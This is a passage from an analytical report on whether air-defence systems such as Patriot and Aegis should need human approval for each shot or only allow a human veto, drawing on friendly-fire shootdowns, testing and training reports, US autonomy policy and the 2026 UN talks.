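The operator should not have fired without a reply from the centre, but this rule was only an order, and the launcher could fire without approval. Janes points out that the centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier and might have realised that the unit was misaligned. Even without a reply, a physical lock that only the centre could release would have saved the aircraft. But it would also have left the unit unable to fire at a real cruise missile whenever its communications failed, and Iran was expecting an attack that night.

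So this case supports a strict form of approval more than it counts against approval in general. Most of the evidence comes from Iran, though, and a Canadian forensic team doubted that it was complete. In Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), the team accepted that a misalignment of about this size would have made the airliner seem to approach from Iraq. But it judged that the error should have been obvious to the unit's commanders, and that Iran's focus on the operator did not fully explain the disaster.

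### The Gettysburg, 2024

The captain of the American cruiser Gettysburg likewise decided to fire at the two Navy F/A-18s in December 2024. Crowe thought Rogers had too little time to resolve his doubts, but the Navy's investigators found that people across the Gettysburg's strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes that finding and the verdict that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent".

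The information was available but had not reached the captain in a usable form. Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The crew's system had tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of friendly, and the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the shots because a helicopter was landing, and that the radar plane overhead was having equipment trouble. Once the crew believed no friendly jets were still flying, they could easily mistake anything approaching the ship for a missile.

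The strike group also had a veto, through command by negation. According to Task & Purpose, the investigators found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Both approval on the cruiser and the veto above it failed. The case strongly supports sharing accurate information, but it gives little reason to prefer approval or veto as the default.

### Three F-15Es and an F-16, 2026

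CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" for the loss of three American F-15Es in March 2026 and gave no further cause. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at them. Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026), which relays the Journal's story, says the incident happened shortly after Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace and one killed six American service members. Janes later called the single-fighter claim uncorroborated.

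Video gives it some support. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes unconfirmed but apparently genuine footage of an F/A-18 near a burning F-15E, probably after the F/A-18 fired a short-range heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told the site that the aircraft's computer can signal when a shot is likely to work, but the missile launches only when the pilot pulls the trigger. He said he could imagine one accidental launch, but not three.

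If the reports are right, a person approved three wrong shots in a row with the targets in sight. A pilot who had decided that the formation was Iranian would probably have made the same mistake about each jet, so asking for a separate decision on each shot would have added little. A second person with different information might have helped. But a ground controller may have caused the mistake by wrongly telling the pilot that the jets were hostile, though the former F/A-18 pilot thought this barely plausible.

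Much less is known about the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Central Command has preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft after Iranian drone and missile threats to ships and American forces (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*). An unnamed American official confirmed that US forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, Associated Press). The full investigation is still open.

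"Incorrect targeting" is the Pentagon's new standard term for friendly fire, so the phrase does not indicate whether a person or a computer misidentified the F-16. Before the preliminary finding, The New York Times reported that another American fighter might have mistaken it for an Iranian missile, according to *CENTCOM подтвердило, что американский F-16 был сбит в результате ошибочной атаки* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. If so, a pilot probably fired, and the case belongs with the others. Until investigators explain how the decision to fire was made, the case is not evidence for or against requiring approval.

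### Nobody has counted the refusals

These shootdowns show that *a* is not zero. People have authorised shots at friendly and civilian aircraft even when their sensors were accurate, as on the Vincennes, and when their colleagues had the time and information to stop them, as in the Gettysburg case.

These cases do not show how large *a* is, because each became known only after somebody fired. Estimating *a* would require dividing the number of wrong approvals by the number of times a crew considered firing at a friendly aircraft. Approval would be almost worthless as a safeguard if crews wrongly approved four out of five such shots, but very good if they wrongly approved four out of 4,000.

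There is some evidence of the missing cases. The Gettysburg tracked a third friendly aircraft that night and did not fire at it. FlightGlobal reports that four flights left Tehran's main airport between 05:00 and 05:39 on the morning of the Flight 752 disaster, after the air defence unit had moved and become misaligned. The Canadian team thought it very likely that the unit had contacted its commanders about earlier departures. If it did, requiring approval may have protected several airliners before it failed to protect Flight 752. But if the operator never took those flights for threats, they are not evidence for or against requiring approval.

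A US official told CNN that near-fratricides "have been common" in the Strait of Hormuz, because aircraft defending ships have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are shooting at. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* repeats the remark but doesn't give the number of incidents. Some presumably ended well because a pilot looked again and held fire, while in others a missile may have missed.

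The harms of requiring approval are just as poorly documented. A list of mistaken shootdowns leaves out any missile that got through while someone waited for permission. Patriot crews had their firing authority withdrawn in 2003, but no Iraqi missile tested the change.

It is also unfair to compare these cases with the single clear example of automatic fire at a friendly jet, the loss of Nathan White's F/A-18. People make most decisions to shoot at aircraft, so they would make most of the mistakes even if they were considerably more reliable than the software. Commanders also tend to avoid automatic fire where they expect friendly aircraft, as the Stark's captain did, so the software would make few such mistakes however unreliable it was.

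## Can design, training and staffing make a veto work?

Changing the default does little to help a crew who are certain that a friendly jet is a missile. Most proposals for improving the veto therefore try to change what the crew see, what they know, or who else can catch the mistake. The US armed forces have tried several of these since 2003, with mixed results.

### Defaults, alerts and displays

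A single default for every target exposes aircraft to a rule meant for missiles. Separate defaults for each target type did not save the Navy pilot Nathan White in 2003, because Patriot's screens showed his jet as a missile. Setting the default by sector avoids some of this risk, because it depends on where a track is instead of how the software classifies it. A battery could hold fire in the corridor that returning jets use and fire automatically elsewhere. However, an enemy may find the corridor, and the crew have more rules to remember.

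Earlier alerts lengthen the veto window, but too many of them can overwhelm a crew. Kahn and colleagues cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 in their 2024 study of automation bias for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). When ice disrupted the aircraft's speed readings, the autopilot shut off. So many warnings followed that the pilots did not recognise that the aircraft had stalled, and it crashed into the Atlantic. A missile defence display could limit early alerts to tracks whose classification is doubtful, if the software can identify them.

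Crews also need to see why the software has classified a track as a missile. In White's case they had to press a tab to see the target's speed, and the interceptors launched before anyone did. A better display would put the speed, the change in altitude and any IFF reply beside the symbol. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites the psychologist Gary Klein's warning that software which filters information can hide the cues experts rely on and stop novices from learning them. Even with a better display, the crew may not read the evidence. The paper also cites research in which operators who received a recommended decision checked the underlying information less carefully.

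Showing the software's confidence as a percentage would help the crew only if testers had measured how often the software is right in that kind of situation. If the display shows "90% missile" for tracks that turn out to be missiles half the time, the crew would be better off without the percentage.

Mode indicators address the mistake of the tactical director who ordered launchers to ready without realising that this would fire them. A label reading "automatic" is easy to overlook, but a message that returning any launcher to ready will fire at a particular track would be much harder to misunderstand and should take little work to add.

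The aviation cases in the CSET study suggest that crews also need to know about every change to the automation. Airbus builds in hard limits that stop a pilot from flying dangerously, while a determined pilot can override Boeing's soft limits. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both approaches are safe when the manufacturer applies them consistently. But Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max without explaining it well to pilots, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Pilots could override MCAS, but US investigators found that they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. A veto that depends on similar assumptions about missile crews could fail in the same way.

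### Independent evidence and automatic holds

None of these displays helps much if the crew and the software share bad data. Suppose again that 80% of the software's errors come from such data, and that the operator misses all of these and half of the others. She then misses 90% of the errors. Training her to miss only a quarter of the others would reduce this only to 85%, whereas a second source of data that made half of the shared-data errors as easy to catch as the others would reduce it to 70%. Doing both would reduce it to 55%.

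A second source can be as simple as a list of expected flights. Philip Coyle, an adviser to the Center for Defense Information, argued in SpaceNews that commanders should tell Patriot operators which aircraft are likely to fly over them. He also thought operators could have more say in the decision to fire without much delay. The list has to be accurate and reach the battery, but it costs far less than a new radar.

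The information also has to influence the person who decides. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, recounts that the frigate Sides was 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes when the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The crew of the Sides had a less advanced radar but correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and the Vincennes fired anyway.

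The Army's expensive answer is IBCS, the network that lets Patriot launchers use data from other radars. *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*, from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), shows that testers found deficiencies before and during the main operational test, and that the Army still had to demonstrate the corrections in 2024. The office also assessed how well soldiers could operate the network and whether their training was adequate, but put the details in a classified report. Pierce's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (2025) reports that follow-on testing ended in October 2025 with a flight test against two manoeuvring cruise missiles. Such a test can show that the network engages real threats, but it is no evidence that soldiers would refuse a wrong shot. A network can also spread a false track to every battery at once.

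Designers can also make the system hold fire when its sources disagree. Patriot has had a limited version of this since the 1980s, in which certain IFF replies just before launch put the target on hold. A broader rule might make the system hold fire when a second radar that should see the object does not.

The rule can also let missiles through. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 10 are friendly aircraft. The second source disagrees about 9 of the 10 aircraft and wrongly disagrees about 2% of the real missiles, or about 20. If the crew release half of those 20 for engagement in time and never release an aircraft, the rule saves nine aircraft and lets ten missiles through. That is worthwhile if losing an aircraft is even slightly worse than letting a missile through. But if only one target in 1,000 is friendly, losing an aircraft has to be about 11 times worse for the rule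 to be worthwhile. An enemy who learns of the rule may also try to create disagreements by jamming one of the radars.

### Training for the software's mistakes

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. Drills work well for setting up a launcher, where the steps always come in the same order. But Hawley and colleagues say that a trainee learning to fight an air battle could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about the job as a whole.

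Hawley sets two requirements for users of a system like Patriot. They must accept that the system makes mistakes, and learn from experience when to trust it. They must also develop deep expertise by working through hard cases. In practice, an instructor would give a crew ambiguous tracks that were not in the briefing, then go through why each decision was right or wrong. Hawley and colleagues warn that a scenario loses its value after about three uses, because crews recognise it and start to play it like a game.

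Simulators are valuable because real errors are rare. If the software misclassifies one track in 10,000 and a crew sees 50 tracks a day, the crew will encounter an error about once in 200 days. An instructor can show them five errors in a morning. But crews may then come to expect errors that often and veto valid engagements, so they also need to know roughly how often the software is wrong and which conditions mislead it, such as radars interfering with each other. Training can also become a series of drills on known errors, which leaves crews unprepared for new ones.

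This kind of training takes time. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex job. They compared how long it took to qualify for several similar jobs in the mid-2000s.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months |
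| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28 to 40 months |

The American assistants also spent more than half of their initial course on maintenance, while Israeli control officers and assistants trained only for the air battle and came off alert duty if they failed a periodic exam. The comparison contains no error rates, so it does not show that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes, and the 31 months include time in more junior roles. But the American figures are far below both those for the other jobs and the research estimate.

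Longer training also requires expert instructors and soldiers who stay in the job. The Army moves people to other posts, which suits a career in command but interrupts them as they build expertise. Hawley and colleagues point to the career path of Army pilots as an alternative. Many of these pilots are warrant officers, technical specialists who keep flying throughout their careers.

### What the Army changed and what testers found

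Hawley thinks the most important change the Army made after 2003 was accepting that Patriot is not always right. The Army also added oversight to the decision to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught soldiers to query the system about its classifications. In a letter published in Armed Forces Journal as *Controlling armed robots* (2011), Hawley wrote that the Army was "backing away (albeit slowly)" from fully automatic mode. But in 2017 he reported that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still left the job before they became proficient.

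Experts disagree about whether these changes solved the problem. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) states in a footnote that the problems behind the shootdowns "have since been corrected" in the system and its training. A year later, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced something new.

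The Pentagon's test reports support Hawley on training. In 2016 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wrote that in tests of three successive software versions, training had not adequately prepared operators for complex engagements. The Army ran the earliest of those tests in 2006 and 2007, according to *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. DOT&E recommended better Patriot training in its 2011 report and was still recommending it in its 2017 report. In 2018 it reported that "long-standing shortfalls" in training continued in the next version, PDB-8, and that testers had found new problems in how soldiers and equipment worked together.

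The Army designed PDB-8 partly to reduce two problems that crews had in 2003, false tracks and poor identification. In development tests in 2015 and 2016, it did not always classify targets properly, and its IFF performed worse than the previous version's until the Army changed the software. In the final tests, PDB-8's overall performance was rated comparable to its predecessor's or better. The public reports do not state whether any crew fired at a friendly aircraft, and "complex engagements" could refer mainly to missile raids. The reports are good evidence that training remained weak, but they do not measure how well crews use a veto.

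The tests may also have been too easy. In 2016 DOT&E asked the Army to use soldiers with a representative range of skill, to launch targets without announcing them, and to test Patriot in exercises with many kinds of aircraft. Since at least 2011 it had also wanted a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, the kind of missile Patriot mistook the Tornado for in 2003. The Army postponed one until 2021 because it had no suitable target, so testers went years without the flight data they wanted to check their models of such missiles. DOT&E has since listed a report on a test of the next version, PDB-8.1, but the listing includes no findings.

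Hawley partly blames the way the Pentagon buys weapons. Officials fix the specifications early, engineers build to them, and soldiers test the system thoroughly only when the design is nearly finished. By then a confusing display is expensive to change. His third requirement is to let experienced operators try prototypes while engineers can still redesign them. These trials would add expense and delay, and programme offices mostly measure cost and schedule.

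### Patriot and Aegis

Some problems that look technical may come from how a service organises the work. Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, which can also engage targets automatically unless someone stops it. They argue that the Army organised itself to favour the machine's decisions and the Navy to favour human ones.

Aegis crews control the automation through "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules they enter. A rule can specify a track's range, bearing, altitude, speed, course and IFF reply. Some rules identify tracks or remove clutter from the screen. Under a doctrine called Auto SM, the system picks out threats and notifies the crew, who must fire manually. The system fires under Auto-Special unless somebody halts it. A crew could in principle allow automatic fire only at fast, low objects coming from one direction, which is the kind of separate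 default that critics want for Patriot.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire | Automatic mode | Auto-Special doctrine |
| Who sets the rules | Units choose among criteria the Army supplied, in the 1987 design | The ship's crew write them before deployment and should update them in a new area |
| Who normally decides to fire | The control station crew or their battalion, within higher orders | The ship's commanding officer |
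| Usual practice | Automatic against ballistic missiles in 2003 | A human decision before each engagement |

The Navy backs up its practice with a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the missile launchers. The switch is hard to overlook, but it is not specific to any one target. If Auto-Special were active when someone turned the key to allow firing, the system could presumably engage any track that already qualified, much as Patriot did when its launchers came off standby.

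The flexibility of Aegis also makes it harder to understand. Montgomery, a Navy commander who interviewed Aegis operators, found that they distrusted automatic fire partly because they did not fully understand how the doctrine statements interact. They also knew that radar can show objects that do not exist and miss real ones.

Differences in mission explain some of the contrast. Montgomery notes that Patriot crews in 2003 were at war and expected a narrow range of threats. An Aegis ship may patrol near a rival's forces in peacetime, where one mistaken launch could start a conflict, so the Navy has more reason to insist on a human decision. It also has more people available to make that decision. Several qualified sailors help identify a track, while a Patriot control station has two soldiers at its consoles. But the Army's mission in 2003 does not fully justify its choice of mode, because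 friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

The Navy's own mistakes are a bigger problem for the comparison. An Aegis crew shot down Flight 655 even though the system had recorded the flight correctly. The Navy then spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions, and its researchers recommended training in adaptive thinking and teamwork. In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. Navy investigators blamed poor team training, among other things.

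A crew that distrusts the machine is not necessarily cautious about firing, either. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual as evidence that sailors learn to doubt their equipment. The manual warns that IFF may be faulty, but adds that if time is short and no correct reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that advice would still shoot at a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

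Montgomery draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Vincennes, arguing that the human backstop can itself be dangerous. She imagines an American destroyer in the South China Sea with its launchers locked when supersonic missiles appear. By the time the crew sound the alarm, they have less than five seconds left. That time pressure is realistic, and the scenario is a good argument for having automatic fire available against missiles, but a weak one for using it on a track that might be an airliner.

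### Learning from near misses

Hawley wants air defence units to become what the organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call high-reliability organisations. Their examples include air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, which do dangerous work with very few serious accidents. One air traffic manager told Hawley and colleagues that 99.9% reliability would mean several dozen noticeable incidents every working day.

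People in these organisations treat a near miss as a warning and look for its cause. They distrust simple explanations, keep senior staff in touch with front-line work, and practise recovering from errors. In an emergency, the person who knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank. Patriot units did the reverse in 2003, when warnings about false missile tracks did not reach the crews who needed them. Sharing these warnings quickly would have taken little effort and could have given White's side a reason to hesitate.

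Hawley wrote in 2017 that Army Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organisations. Becoming one is hard because people tire of staying wary when nothing goes wrong, and because submariners and air traffic controllers had to build cultures that sometimes clash with their parent organisations. It is also unclear how far high-reliability habits spread beyond the units that develop them. Carrier flight decks are considered high-reliability organisations, yet the Gettysburg fired on jets from the carrier it was escorting.

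### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

The deeper objection is that no reform can make people good at vetoing a machine's decisions. Hawley and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then rely on a person to spot the machine's mistakes. More accurate software does not solve the problem, because people check it less, and Hawley doubts that training can solve it.

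Scharre also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called some disasters "normal accidents". In a complex system, small faults combine in ways nobody predicted. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly sets off another, people have no time to work out what is happening. At Three Mile Island the operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A missile crew with 25 seconds could not have found either. On this view, designers can make such accidents rarer but cannot prevent them all.

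Defenders of the veto can argue that it is worthwhile if it prevents enough wrong shots to outweigh its drawbacks. Hawley himself says that human factors researchers are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, though poor at predicting when. Crews can therefore practise for the likely errors, and designers can add holds and allow more time for a veto, so that an error leads less quickly to a launch. Air traffic controllers show that people can do demanding monitoring work very reliably, but they stay in practice by directing aircraft all day, whereas missile crews mostly wait.

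Scharre's best example of a person catching a machine's error is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 a new warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve more than five, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. But Petrov had minutes to think and a reason for doubt that did not come from the satellites, while a Patriot crew looking at a single missile symbol may have neither.

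## What law and policy require of a human veto

Neither US policy nor the law of war requires a person to approve each shot or sets a minimum length for the veto window. The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that a weapon's commanders and operators must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one.

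### Where a veto fits in the directive

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons whose operators can override them, so it covers Patriot and Phalanx in their automatic modes. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Patriot works this way in semi-automatic mode.

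Command by veto falls under the directive's subcategory of operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators must be able to step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the closest the directive comes to a standard for a veto. A limit on damage works better than a fixed number of seconds because the time available varies widely with the threat. But the wording could cover a weapon whose operator can stop only the second shot, if the Pentagon considers the damage from the first acceptable. The requirement also concerns the weapon's design, so a weapon could qualify even if the crew on duty are too tired or too poorly trained to use the veto.

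Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The table shows which weapons are exempt from this review. All the examples except Phalanx are illustrations.

| Type of weapon | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | A missile battery that fires only at tracks its operator selects | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against time-critical or saturation attacks | Phalanx in automatic mode | No |
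| Operator-supervised, defending a deployed drone or uncrewed vessel | A gun on an uncrewed boat | No |
| Operator-supervised, used to attack | A drone swarm that an operator can recall | Yes |
| Autonomous, with no way to override it | A missile that finds its own target after launch | Yes |

The exemption in the second row rests on the saturation argument and applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, not people. That argument depends on keeping friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area, but the exemption does not require this, and its wording does not exclude crewed aircraft. The exemption in the third row is looser still, since it applies even when an attack is slow enough for a person to approve every shot.

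An exempt weapon still needs the usual testing and a legal review. Commanders must also get senior approval before using it in a way the exemption does not cover, such as attacking. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

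### Judgment without a human in the loop

The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional.

He uses Phalanx to show what the directive requires instead. A commander authorises the gun to protect the ship, and an operator switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a person can handle. In his view, these two decisions supply the human judgment. Neither is about a particular missile, and his explanation does not rely on the operator's power to stop the gun.

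Another of Horowitz's examples has no veto. An operator launches a future air-to-air missile where communications are jammed, the missile's own software searches for a target, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz thinks the commander's authorisation and the operator's decision to launch are enough. A veto can therefore exempt defensive weapons from senior review, but the Pentagon can field other weapons without a veto.

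Horowitz also says that the US government has consistently opposed the term "meaningful human control" because it implies closer supervision than many existing precision-guided weapons receive. He is right that crews cannot recall many guided missiles after launch. But a person usually chose the missile's target, whereas an automatic air defence system may fire at a track that nobody has examined. His comparison is therefore a better argument for giving up the power to recall a missile than for giving up the choice of target.

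The word "appropriate" is a bigger weakness. Klare (2023) points out in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the 2023 revision again left the phrase undefined. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says the vagueness is deliberate, citing a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon is operating. That is reasonable, but the directive gives no example of an inappropriate level, so an outsider cannot tell whether a five-second veto near a busy airport would breach it.

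Its rules are more specific about displays, which must make clear what operators have to do "and which actions the system will perform", and show the system's status. The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment. That is harder to ensure, as the long-standing shortfalls in Patriot training show.

### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine, its official guidance on choosing what to attack. It did not release the document, but a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV quotes it. A chapter on the future predicts a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

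The chapter is a forecast and does not authorise any weapon. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. "Monitoring" is weaker than "veto", because a person can monitor a system without being able to stop it in time.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official attributed the claim that an operator has always been in the loop to Directive 3000.09, but the 2023 text contains no such claim. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Phalanx, unless "the loop" includes whoever switches the weapon on, or the department does not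 count older rule-based software as AI.

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition leaves open whether the correction must come before a shot, since an operator who switches off a battery after it has hit a friendly jet has also taken corrective action.

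The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, so the public does not know whether a revision would change the rules on supervision. The Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. This change could affect networks such as the Army's IBCS. Reviewers would then have to ask who in the network can stop a shot, including people far from the launcher.

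*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would require weapons to allow human supervision, include a means of intervening or terminating, and have a fail-safe that gives people manual control. It would also require that controllers receive adequate monitoring data and that the system record how it selected targets.

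If these rules cover every autonomous weapon, supervision would become a legal duty instead of a way to avoid senior review. The missile in Horowitz's example, which nobody can recall, would be hard to justify. The bill would still not require a person to approve each shot, and NOTUS reports that it does not specify what human judgment involves.

The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be useful whichever default people favour, because nobody has counted how often crews stop a wrong shot. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, Liang was unsure whether Congress would pass the Senate framework.

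### What the law of war requires

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists the main duties: armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties in the most detail. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

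Article 57 of the protocol requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, so launching an interceptor qualifies. For fighting at sea or in the air, Article 57 adds a more general duty to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses.

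A veto is an obvious way to meet the duty to cancel an attack, but only if someone can recognise the mistake. That person needs evidence that could show the target is civilian, enough time to act before the interceptor hits, and a practical way to stop the engagement. A hold on a single track is practical. The 1987 Patriot switch was much less so because it made the battery lose all its tracks, and a crew could reasonably decide it was too dangerous to use during a raid.

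The law requires a crew to do only what is feasible. Suppose the screen shows an airliner as a missile, and the crew have ten seconds to veto the shot and no flight plan to check. They probably breach no duty if they let the system fire. But the officer who chose automatic mode beside a civilian air route had much longer to think. She could have obtained the flight schedule, set a no-fire zone or required approval for each shot, and a court could ask why she did not. A short veto window therefore makes the decision to use automatic mode more important legally.

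Software can also do some of the cancelling, as it does after Patriot's final IFF query. The protocol does not explicitly require a person to make the last check. However, according to Anews, the Red Cross has warned that the rules protecting civilians are hard to follow when people cannot predict or limit what a weapon will do.

The rules on distinction protect civilians, so they would not have protected the British Tornado or Nathan White's F/A-18, which were military aircraft shot down by their own side. The Pentagon's directive is broader. It requires the department to minimise "unintended engagements", which include the use of force against anyone or anything that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It adds that this does not mean reducing the risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". The directive therefore allows some risk of mistaken shots, because eliminating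 it would let real threats through.

### Two more years of UN talks

Countries have discussed rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block a new rule. Before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding.

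Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

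The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ship's gun that fires at missiles would probably fall into the restricted group. It is less clear how these rules would apply to Patriot when aircraft are nearby. An aircraft is an object, but it usually has people in it, and software that works predictably against ballistic missiles may be unpredictable in a crowded sky.

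### Is the power to override enough?

US policy grants some exemptions only if people can override the weapon, but it does not require that power for every weapon. China has put more weight on it in the UN talks. In a 2022 working paper, China listed being impossible to terminate among the features of unacceptable weapons, and said highly autonomous weapons could be acceptable if people can suspend them at any time. On that view, a veto could be enough, although people who can suspend a weapon may not have time to stop its first shot.

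American allies use other terms. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, and a related document refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care and clear human responsibility. None of these specifies which contexts need which kind of control, so any of them could allow command by veto against missiles but require approval to fire on a possible airliner, or allow command by veto in both cases.

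Campaigners at Stop Killer Robots want a stricter test. They would ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, so a nominal power to override would not be enough. Applying such a ban to air defence would mean deciding whether an operator with only a few seconds to veto has meaningful control.

The American and Chinese presidents discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Neither wording specifies whether a person must approve a shot, be able to veto it, or only have switched the weapon to automatic an hour earlier.
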